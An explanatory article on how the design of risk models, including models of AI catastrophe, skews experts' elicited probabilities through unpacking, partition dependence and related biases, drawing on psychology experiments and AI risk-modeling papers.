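# How the structure of a risk model shifts the probabilities people give: partition dependence, unpacking and anchoring

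## How a risk model turns judgments into one probability

A risk model breaks a feared outcome into smaller events, assigns each a probability, and combines the probabilities into one figure by fixed rules. Engineers developed the practice for missiles and nuclear reactors, where many of the numbers come from records of how often parts fail. In models of AI catastrophe, many come from people's judgments, which depend partly on the model's structure. Psychologists have studied several such effects since the 1970s. Replacing a general description of an event with a list of its components (unpacking) can change how probable the event seems. People's answers also drift toward equal probabilities for the events listed (partition dependence) and toward any number they have just seen (anchoring). These effects matter for AI because people disagree about their direction. Some think that models with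 many stages make catastrophe look too unlikely, while others think that long lists of pathways make it look too likely.

### Why the numbers come from people

An elicited probability is one that an analyst obtains by asking a person rather than computing it from data. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the events "have not occurred", as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of a workshop with 22 experts.

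There are records of lesser failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. But an incident report describes a single run, and an evaluation typically measures how often agents go wrong within a fixed number of steps, which cannot be converted into a chance per attempt. Estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe from these sources would take a lot of guesswork. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note one partial exception to the shortage of data, since the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk.

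Tests of AI systems do not fill the gap either. They can indicate that a system has some dangerous capability, but they are poor at measuring how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow, so analysts ask experts. Jackson and colleagues regard this as partly a way of compensating for weak evaluations, and warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. The resulting numbers are best read as degrees of belief, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes them. An expert who gives 10% for a disaster is reporting how strongly they expect it, and can revise the figure as evidence comes in.

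### Trees, partitions and the leftover branch

Two kinds of diagram organise most such models, and reactor engineering contributed much to both. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use either on a large scale.

A fault tree starts from a failure and traces it back to its causes through logical gates. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a plant loses all its on-site direct current only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. With an OR gate, any one of the events below it is enough. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test.

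An event tree runs the other way, from a first event forward through a sequence of steps. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, gives a simple example for a reactor. It starts with a broken pipe, then branches on whether there is electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, and whether the remaining systems remove and contain the radioactive material. The branches end in releases that range from very small to very large. Touzet and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart that starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model capable of highly convincing phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access). It then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect them, and whether critical infrastructure falls. Every number after the first in such a tree is a conditional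 probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened.

According to Vesely and colleagues, the events below an OR gate are the same event as the one above it, restated with a specific cause, rather than causes of it. For example, a valve that someone closed by mistake is still a closed valve. An OR gate therefore only redescribes the event at its top, provided that the list of events below it is complete. The list is often incomplete, and Vesely and colleagues caution in their handbook that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges most credible.

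A partition is a list of events that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Fox and Clemen (2005) note in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that asking for the probability of each event in a partition is one of the most popular ways to elicit judgments. Nobody can name every cause of a complicated event, so the list usually needs a residual branch, "all other causes", for those not named. In a question about death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", which Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) discuss in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, the residual is "some other natural cause".

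Risk models also differ in their overall structure. In a conjunctive model, the outcome requires every one of several conditions, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities, and the total can never exceed the probability of any single condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several pathways is enough, so the total can never fall below the probability of the likeliest pathway. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an AI example of each. Joseph Carlsmith's model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI has six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares describes several conditions, any of which could bring ruin. The entry rightly adds that both structures are simplifications, since a disaster might require either two conditions together or a third one alone.

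### The rules that coherent probabilities obey

Three rules do nearly all the work.

The first is that the probabilities of the parts of a partition add up to the probability of the whole. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, illustrate this with a stranger in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. This holds even though he is a single case with no frequency to consult.

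The chain rule covers stages:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Multiplying probabilities this way works for any number of stages, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. A three-stage version by Wisakanto and colleagues, quoted by Murray and colleagues, multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability of misuse given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. Someone estimating the last probability has to picture a world in which the capability exists and somebody is already misusing it, which may be very different from the present one.

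For pathways that are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the rule is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the separate pathways. The product is the chance that no pathway occurs, and the outcome happens if at least one does. Adding the probabilities instead would double-count any future in which two pathways occur.

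None of this determines what the probabilities should be. Probability theory, in Tversky and Kahneman's words, "merely imposes constraints on the relations among them", so one person may give 2% for a catastrophe and another 60%, and both may be coherent. One strong constraint is that redescribing an event should leave its probability unchanged, because the rules assign probabilities to events, and the wording of a question or the layout of a diagram is not part of the event. Hadjichristidis and colleagues call this description invariance.

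An engineer with known failure rates meets the demand almost automatically. Vesely and colleagues work through an example with a pair of valves that must operate in two phases. In each phase, at least one valve must open, and both must be closed at the end. Each valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close in each phase. Adding the probabilities of the ways the pair can fail gives 8 in 10,000. Adding the probabilities of the ways it can succeed and subtracting the total from one gives essentially the same figure but takes more work.

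Tversky and Kahneman observe that people do not normally break everyday events into exhaustive lists of possibilities, or work out the probability of a compound event from its parts. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) starts from the finding that people can judge the same event differently when it is described differently.

Researchers can therefore measure the effect of a description even when nobody knows the right answer. They can randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same event and compare the average answers. Any difference beyond chance is due to the description. This method is especially useful for AI catastrophe, because its true probability is unknown.

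### One disaster as pathways and as stages

An invented example shows what coherence requires. Suppose that a country hands its power grid, water supply and payment network to three AI systems, built separately enough that their failures are independent. The disaster is a national outage of at least one of these services within ten years. For each system, a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a serious malfunction, a 40% chance that the operators miss it if it happens, and a 50% chance that the backup fails if they have missed it. (The numbers are high to make the arithmetic easy to follow.) By the chain rule, each system has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% chance of causing an outage.

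If a risk model shows the disaster as three independent pathways, one for each system that could fail, and each has a 10% probability, the disaster's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1%. Dividing the disaster by how many systems fail gives the same total: 24.3% for exactly one, 2.7% for exactly two and 0.1% for all three.

The same disaster can also be three stages for the country as a whole. Out of 1,000 imagined futures that match the forecaster's beliefs:

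| Stage | Futures that reach it | Probability given the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system malfunctions | 875 | 87.5% |
| Operators miss at least one malfunction | 488 | 55.8% |
| The backup fails for at least one missed malfunction | 271 | 55.5% |

Multiplying the last column gives 27.1% again, as it must, because both diagrams describe the same 271 futures.

The conditional probabilities in the table are higher than the 40% and 50% the forecaster holds for a single system because in many of the 875 futures more than one system has malfunctioned, which gives the operators more chances to miss something. A forecaster who reused the single-system figures would get 0.875 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 17.5%, nearly ten points lower than their own beliefs imply. The three-stage diagram is still valid, but its questions are harder than they look because each answer has to account for every way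 the stage could happen.

### A wrong structure and a distorted judgment

The total can be wrong even if the forecaster judges every named pathway perfectly, because the structure of the model can be wrong. Suppose that a fourth AI system runs air traffic control, with the same 10% chance of an outage, and that such an outage would count as a disaster too. The correct total is then 34.4%, about seven points more than the three-pathway model gives. Jackson and colleagues report the same worry about real models of AI risk, many of which may amount to lower bounds because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Including a stage that the disaster does not need also makes the total too low. If none of the three systems has a backup, an unnoticed malfunction is already a disaster and the correct total is 48.8%, but the model with the unnecessary third stage still gives 27.1%.

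Assuming independence where it does not hold is also a structural mistake, and probably a common one. If the three systems shared one underlying AI model, so that they all failed together or not at all, the chance of disaster would be 10%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Accounting for dependence is laborious, because five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to consider and ten parameters have forty-five.

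The other problem is that a correct structure can still distort the forecaster's judgments. Suppose the forecaster works carefully through the three stages and arrives at 27.1%, but on another day looks at the three pathways side by side and gives each 15%, which makes the total 38.6%. No pathway is missing, no stage is unnecessary and the forecaster has no new information, so the 11.5-point gap comes from the change of layout. The gap doesn't show which total is closer to the truth, and both could be far off.

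The two errors can hide each other. A forecaster who overlooks air traffic control but inflates the other three pathways to 13% each gets a total of 34.1%, almost exactly the correct figure for all four. Adding the missing pathway without correcting the inflated judgments would make the total less accurate.

This is also why the residual branch matters when adding a pathway to a model raises the total. If the old model had no residual branch, the rise may be justified, because the new model covers more futures. But suppose the old model had a branch for "any other AI system", to which the forecaster gave 10%. That branch already included air traffic control, so listing air traffic control separately should only move probability out of the branch, and the total should stay at 34.4%. If the total rises anyway, the description has affected the forecaster's estimate, though not necessarily for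 the worse. A forecaster who had never thought of air traffic control may be correcting an oversight.

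## Unpacking: why naming the parts of an event changes its judged probability

In many experiments, people judged an event more likely when the question named possibilities that a general label already covered, the way "any other AI system" covers air traffic control. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler based a theory of this effect on the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) compares the effect to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the map gets more detailed. But in later experiments, naming unlikely possibilities often made an event seem less likely.

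### How support becomes a probability

In support theory, every description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that a person perceives for it. The evidence can be statistical, such as a homicide rate, or a mere impression, such as how closely a student named Jim fits the stereotype of an engineer. Both examples come from Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. When exactly one of two descriptions must be true, the theory of *Support Theory* gives the judged probability of A rather than B as:

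P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, the description being judged (the focal hypothesis), and s(B) is the support for its rival, B. Two descriptions of the same event can have different support, so people can give them different probabilities.

In the original theory, the parts of an event had the same support when a question named them together as when people judged each part separately and someone added up the results. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky loosened this in 1997, which left two inequalities:

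s(whole) ≤ s(parts named together) ≤ sum of s(parts judged separately)

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call the first inequality implicit subadditivity and the second explicit subadditivity. In their example, the claim that Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure typically has more support than the claim that he will fly there this year. The combined support for the two kinds of trip is higher still when people judge each one separately.

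Suppose a forecaster judging the probability of a national outage within ten years perceives support of 2 for an outage and 8 for no outage. The first row below gives the judged probability. In the second row, the question adds that the outage could come "from an internal fault or an outside attack", which raises support for an outage to 3. In the third, the question instead lists the ways an outage could be avoided (nothing malfunctions, the operators catch the problem, or the backup holds), which raises support for no outage to 12. In the last row, an analyst asks about the fault and the attack in separate questions, and each has support of 2, against 9 for "everything else".

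| How the questions describe the possibilities | Calculation | Probability of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or no outage | 2 / (2 + 8) | 20% |
| Two causes of an outage, named together | 3 / (3 + 8) | 27% |
| Three ways of avoiding an outage | 2 / (2 + 12) | 14% |
| Two causes, judged separately and then added | 2 / (2 + 9), twice | 36% |

The forecaster has the same information throughout. Naming the parts of both sides in one question would bring the answer back to 3 / (3 + 12) = 20%, but only because the support on each side has grown by half.

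Under this formula, two-way judgments always add up to 100%. If the judged probability of an outage is 2/10, the judged probability of no outage is 8/10, because the two questions use the same descriptions and only swap which one is in the numerator. Totals above 100% appear when there are three or more possibilities, because each possibility is named in its own question and compared with a vague "everything else".

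Testing the second inequality also requires a stronger assumption than testing the first. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2009) points out that the first requires only knowing which of two judgments is higher. The second requires assuming that people's answers are quantities that can be meaningfully added. Adding up pathways in a risk model requires the same assumption.

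### Physicians, search planners and other people judging parts

The classic demonstrations use causes of death. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) recounts Tversky and Koehler's finding that people give a higher probability to dying of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to dying of a natural cause. Rottenstreich and Tversky found the same effect for homicide, which people judged more likely when the question mentioned "an acquaintance or a stranger". They also described a criminal trial and asked one group for the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group, asked for the probability of a not guilty verdict or a hung jury, gave higher answers, perhaps because some people in the first group had not thought of a hung jury. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note, however, that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the effect three times and observed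 it only twice.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether physicians show the effect too. They gave 59 hospital doctors in training at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the same possibilities totalled 69% on the long one, while gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Doctors know about appendicitis, but they apparently did not give it full weight when it was included only in "none of the above". Since the answers had to add up to 100%, a tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed items could also have contributed.

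Forgetting cannot explain the next result. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
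| Survives more than ten years | 69% |

These add up to 164%. The outcomes are just stretches of time, so no physician could have overlooked one. All four groups also gave their outcome a higher probability than the rate reported in the medical literature, so in this case the separate judgments were inaccurate as well as incoherent.

Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people "overestimate what is specified, not what is under evaluation". To test whether asking about an outcome is enough to inflate its estimated probability, they gave the same case to 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If asking were enough, the total would also have been well above 100%.

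The effect can also change decisions. In another group of 148 medical students, 20% recommended a brain scan for a woman with fever and headache when the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis. When the notes also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. All the students read the same symptoms and were told that many diagnoses were possible.

Hill studied expert planners of searches for missing people, who routinely work with a residual branch. They divide a map into segments, give each a probability of containing the person, and give another to "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. As teams search segments and find nobody, the planners use Bayes' rule to shift probability to the remaining places. If their initial probability for the rest of the world is too low, they are slow to widen the search. According to Hill, searchers most often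 fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person has left the search area and the planners have not expanded it soon enough.

At a search and rescue conference, Hill showed a map of a Nova Scotia forest where a fictional hunter had gone missing to 32 men who had helped plan about 26 real searches on average. They first estimated the probabilities that the hunter was inside and outside the search area. Half then estimated a probability for each of five segments inside the area, while the other half did so for each of five places where the hunter could have got out. Everyone then estimated the two overall probabilities again.

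The overall estimates changed little. Among planners who had considered the five exits, the estimated probability that the hunter was outside rose from 19% to 22%, and among those who had considered the five segments it fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility whose parts they had just considered. Experience did not seem to help. Of the 16 most experienced planners, 8 showed the effect, compared with 3 of the other 16, though this difference could be due to chance.

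The sums changed much more. The five segments added up to 107% on average, against 82% for the whole search area beforehand, and the five exits added up to 72%, against 19% for the rest of the world. A risk model that adds up pathways would use the 72%, although the same planners said 22% when asked directly a moment later. Some of the gap may come from a misunderstanding. Planners could have read the exit questions as asking where the hunter got out if he did get out, and a total near 100% would then make sense.

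The evidence also affects how far such totals exceed 100%. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of one major at a time, and the questions about each course were mixed in with the others. Only 7 of the 115 gave the four majors a total of 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses that seemed typical of social scientists, such as statistics, than for courses that did not, such as French literature. A statistics course seems to fit all four majors, but it cannot make all four more probable, because the student has exactly one of them.

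Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. Their explanation is that people examine the alternatives less carefully when the possibility in front of them already looks convincing. In their model, "everything else" keeps only a fraction w of the support that its parts would have separately, and w shrinks as support for the focal hypothesis A grows:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive number that sets how quickly the neglect grows. If b is 0.1 and four possibilities each have support of 2, then w is 0.8, "everything else" has support of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and each possibility gets 2 / 6.8, or about 29%. The total is 118%. If new evidence raises every support to 5, w falls to 0.5, each possibility gets 40% and the total rises to 160%. Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern in a murder story with five suspects, where details that incriminated all five raised the total.

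This could distort a survey that asked experts to estimate, one at a time, the share of AI catastrophes that each of four pathways would account for. A year of bad news about all four pathways might make a catastrophe more likely, but the shares would still have to add up to 100%. If the enhancement effect holds, experts would raise all four shares.

### Parts that make an event seem less likely

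In the experiments so far, naming more parts of an event either raised its judged probability or left it unchanged. But Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from a natural cause. This effect, called superadditivity, contradicts support theory, which holds that naming a part should never reduce the support for the whole.

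In 2001 they tested whether the choice of examples was responsible, using 162 first-year students in Durham, England, and Greensboro, North Carolina. One problem described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Other versions asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas, unlike horses, are a typical example of a pet that a child might hate.

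Across all the problems, the average answer to the plain question was 56.2%. Adding a typical example barely changed it (57.3%), but adding an atypical one lowered it to 44.6%. Two further groups answered the plain question after memorising a list of words that included the typical or the atypical example, and both averaged about 55%. The atypical example therefore lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question, not when it was only fresh in memory. The experiment had only seven usable problems, and the pattern was statistically weaker across problems than across people.

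In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found that naming typical examples had no effect on estimates and naming atypical ones lowered them. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from a disease. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret both kinds of description narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of common fatal diseases, while someone who reads the list thinks mostly of the diseases on it, so the listed diseases replace the common ones. If so, an unusual example that is a strong candidate should raise the estimate, and they found evidence for this as well.

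Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz had already challenged the formula in 1999 by showing that two-way judgments can add up to less than 100%. Suppose people give A a 40% chance against B. By the formula, B has one and a half times as much support as A, so B must get 60% when the question is turned around. If people give B 40% as well, no support values can produce both answers. Hadjichristidis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to naming possibilities with little support. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, later found two-way totals both above and below 100%, and they extended the theory to allow for people treating the possibility in the question differently from its rival. Two-way totals therefore won't always be as close to 100% as the 99% from the Toronto medical students.

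In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that spelling out the details of an event, even likely ones, can make the event seem less probable, especially when those details come easily to mind anyway. They think the longer description makes the event feel more complicated, and that people take the complexity as a sign that it is improbable.

Another factor is how much the examples differ from one another. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Another version listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Pilot studies had matched the two sets for how typical the examples were and how much support they had, so the main difference was that the second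 set covered more of Europe.

In the first experiment, with 12 events of this kind, answers averaged about 55% with diverse examples and 49% with similar ones. Answers to questions without examples fell in between, so listing examples could raise or lower the estimate. The gap was almost the same in a second experiment with 131 people, and about five points in a third with 494 people, which used questions about cars and illnesses.

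The gap does not seem to arise because people misread the question, for example by taking a list of Eastern European cities to mean that it is only about Eastern Europe. A separate test with 102 people found signs of such misreadings in 3 of the 12 events, but the gap was similar for the other nine. The last experiment left even less room for misunderstanding. It described a lottery with tickets numbered 1 to 100 and a person who held every ticket above 50. Participants judged how probable it was that this person would win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets", or with numbers 57, 74, 89 or any other. The chance is exactly 50% either way, but people rated it slightly higher with the spread-out numbers (3.98 on a six-point scale) than with the similar ones (3.68).

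### Memory, attention, sampling and noise

Tversky and Koehler proposed two reasons why naming parts raises an estimate. A list can remind people of something they would have overlooked, or it can draw attention to something they already know about. If reminding were the only reason, naming obvious possibilities would have no effect. Reminding explains the hung jury well but the heart attack patient poorly, because nobody could forget the patient's possible outcomes. The diversity experiments are also evidence against reminding. People who had read diverse examples thought of items from slightly more categories (2.99 on average, compared with 2.76), but this did not account for their higher estimates.

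Attention explains the heart attack result better. But it also predicts that naming typical examples should raise an estimate, and Sloman and colleagues found no such rise. Neither reason can explain why naming horses lowered an estimate. For that to happen, the named examples have to displace better ones, as Sloman and colleagues suggest, or people have to average the support for the examples instead of adding it, a possibility Hadjichristidis and colleagues raised in 2001. They suspected that people add when they think about frequencies and average when they judge how well something fits a description, which may be why homicide and pets gave different results.

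Brenner and Koehler measured what happens inside "everything else" more closely. They gave each unnamed possibility its own weight, the fraction of its support that still counts when the question does not mention it. For three possibilities, B, C and D, the formula is:

s(everything except A) = w₁ × s(B) + w₂ × s(C) + w₃ × s(D)

Brenner and Koehler give the example of an election with a popular incumbent and three challengers. A person judging the incumbent's chances may think only about why the incumbent could lose, without considering any specific challenger. When judging the weakest challenger, the same person is more likely to consider the stronger candidates one by one. The unnamed rivals would then get lower weights when the incumbent is judged, which inflates the incumbent's probability more than the weakest challenger's. In four experiments, Brenner and Koehler found that the weights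 depended on both the unnamed possibility and the group it belonged to. The weights don't explain why people neglect each possibility, only how much, but they predict that the pathway a forecaster considers most likely will gain the most from being judged alone.

In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) explain both the rises and the falls with one process. In their model, people estimate the probability of an event by thinking of a few possibilities and counting how many belong to it. Each new possibility tends to resemble the last, and people stay longer with likely possibilities than with unlikely ones. The examples in the question determine where they start. Someone who starts from heart disease stays there longer, which adds to the count for natural causes. The count ends up lower for someone who starts from asthma, because they soon move on, perhaps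 to an accident.

Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in the same experimental setup by changing which examples they named. Their model also implies that the starting point matters less as people consider more possibilities, so the distortion should shrink when people have more time to think and grow when they are under pressure. Their experiments partly confirmed this. Like the attention explanation, the model has difficulty explaining cases where naming typical examples made no difference, although the rise in judged probability may be small when people would have started from those examples anyway.

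*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers an explanation for the excessive totals that involves no preference for named possibilities at all. Suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those that fit, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. If the true share of fitting cases is P, the average estimate is:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

Average estimates are too high for low probabilities and too low for high ones. With d at 5%, an event with a probability of 20% gets an average estimate of 23%. If the event is split into five equally likely parts, each part has a probability of 4% and gets an average estimate of 8.6%, so the five estimates add up to 43%. The average estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, because their errors cancel.

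This mechanism probably contributes, but it cannot by itself account for the heart attack result. With a single error rate, no average estimate can be lower than d. The physicians gave death in hospital only 14%, so d could be at most 14%, and the estimates for the four outcomes could add up to at most 128%, not the observed 164%. Random error also does not explain why an estimate falls when the example is horses but not when it is tarantulas.

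### What this predicts for a list of AI pathways

Most of these experiments concerned everyday events or medicine, so applying them to AI catastrophe takes some extrapolation. The judged probability depends heavily on whether people give one answer for the whole list or a separate one for each pathway.

When a question lists several pathways to catastrophe and asks for one overall probability, listing typical and plausible pathways should raise the answer, mainly if respondents had overlooked them. Listing plausible pathways that everyone already had in mind may have little effect, or even lower the answer slightly, as in Redden and Frederick's studies. Far-fetched pathways may lower it considerably. For example, people might give a lower probability to an AI catastrophe "through a revolt of household robots or in some other way" than to an AI catastrophe of any kind, although the two are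 the same event. A varied list, such as a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a financial collapse, should produce a somewhat higher answer than a list of three kinds of cyberattack.

When people estimate each pathway in a separate question, by contrast, a far-fetched one adds to the total unless they give it exactly zero or lower their other answers to make room. Random error alone could make long lists misleading. With d at 5%, even a pathway with no chance of happening would get an average estimate of 5%, and ten such pathways would add 50 percentage points to a simple sum. Hill's five exits suggest that even with much shorter lists, experienced people can give answers that add up to far more than their own overall estimates.

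Dasgupta and colleagues list a "dud alternative effect" among the known biases, in which an outcome seems more likely when people see it next to implausible alternatives. A survey that offered far-fetched reasons why AI might turn out fine could therefore make catastrophe look more likely.

Respondents will also disagree about which pathways are far-fetched. An AI system escaping its developers' control is a standard scenario to many safety researchers, but it may sound like science fiction to someone who thinks of AI risk mainly as fraud or job losses. Naming it could leave the researchers' estimates almost unchanged. It could lower the other person's estimate, or raise it if the idea is new to them and convincing.

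## Partition dependence: how splitting, merging and omitting branches moves the estimate

Most of the unpacking experiments changed the wording of a single question. The analyst who draws a risk model also chooses how many branches an expert has to fill in, and that number itself affects the answers. When people divide 100% among the branches of a diagram, their answers drift toward an equal share for each. An event therefore tends to gain probability when the analyst splits it into several branches and lose probability when the analyst merges it with other events. If the analyst omits the event, people fail to add much of its probability to the branch for "all other causes".

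### A car that would not start

The classic demonstration is in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), first published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also gives its main figures. The researchers showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The instructions asked students to think of 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and to estimate how many of those delays each branch had caused, making sure the answers added up to 100. The instructions also said that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

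Ninety-three people saw this full tree, and another 29 saw a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The people who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to those three branches. On the pruned tree, such failures belonged under "other", so its share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%.

| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree | Expected if the missing causes moved to "other" | Expected if people forgot the missing causes |
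|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Other | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The last column assumes that people gave no thought to the missing causes and divided the 100% among the four remaining branches in their old proportions. The actual answers are within about a percentage point of those figures. "Other" nearly doubled, but it would have grown almost as much if nobody had thought of the starting system or the ignition.

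A third group of 26 saw the opposite tree, with the battery, fuel and engine branches missing. They gave "Other" 22.7% when it should have been 61.1%. Their estimate was still far too low, but higher than the 16.7% expected if they had completely forgotten the missing branches. Perhaps people remember a flat battery more easily than a faulty starter.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, also underestimated "other" when branches were missing. The 13 who saw the full tree gave it 6.0%. The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics' "other" branch included about 41% of the probability of the missing causes, compared with 16% for students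 who saw the same pruned tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still left out more than half of that probability.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when the tree split it into two.

### Forgotten causes, unclear categories and trust in the diagram

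"Other" may stay too small for several reasons. People may not think of causes that the tree omits. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a corroded battery cable under "battery" when the analyst would have counted it as part of the starting system. Or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust explained the result, it would hardly be a bias, because someone who knows little about cars has good reason to think that an expert's diagram covers the main faults.

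Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the causes or categories were unclear. Participants had definite expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in the probability given to "other".

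This makes it harder to defend the low answers as sensible trust in the analyst. It also suggests that clearer definitions would solve only part of the problem, because a definition doesn't bring unmentioned causes to mind.

### The pull toward equal shares

Availability cannot explain every effect of this kind. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen also found partition dependence with continuous quantities, where the branches are ranges of a number. People are unlikely to overlook a range, just as the physicians were unlikely to overlook one of the heart attack patient's possible outcomes.

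In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, they suggest that people begin with the ignorance prior, an equal share for each event on the list, and then adjust it too little for what they know. The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines the two ingredients in a weighted average, which one can write as:

judged P = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × underlying belief

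Here n is the number of branches and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. Suppose w is 0.25 and a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance. If the question has two branches, the event and its absence, the forecaster's answer is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 20%. If the question has five branches and the event is still one of them, the answer is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 12.5%. With ten branches, the equal share is also 10%, so the answer matches the forecaster's belief. With 20, the answer is 8.75%, which is below that belief.

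An event split across several branches gets an equal share for each one. If four of the five branches are different ways for the event to happen, equal shares would give it 80%, and the forecaster's answers for those four branches add up to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%. So the same belief of 10% can lead to an estimate of 12.5% or 27.5% from two five-branch diagrams, depending on whether the analyst has divided the event or its alternatives more finely.

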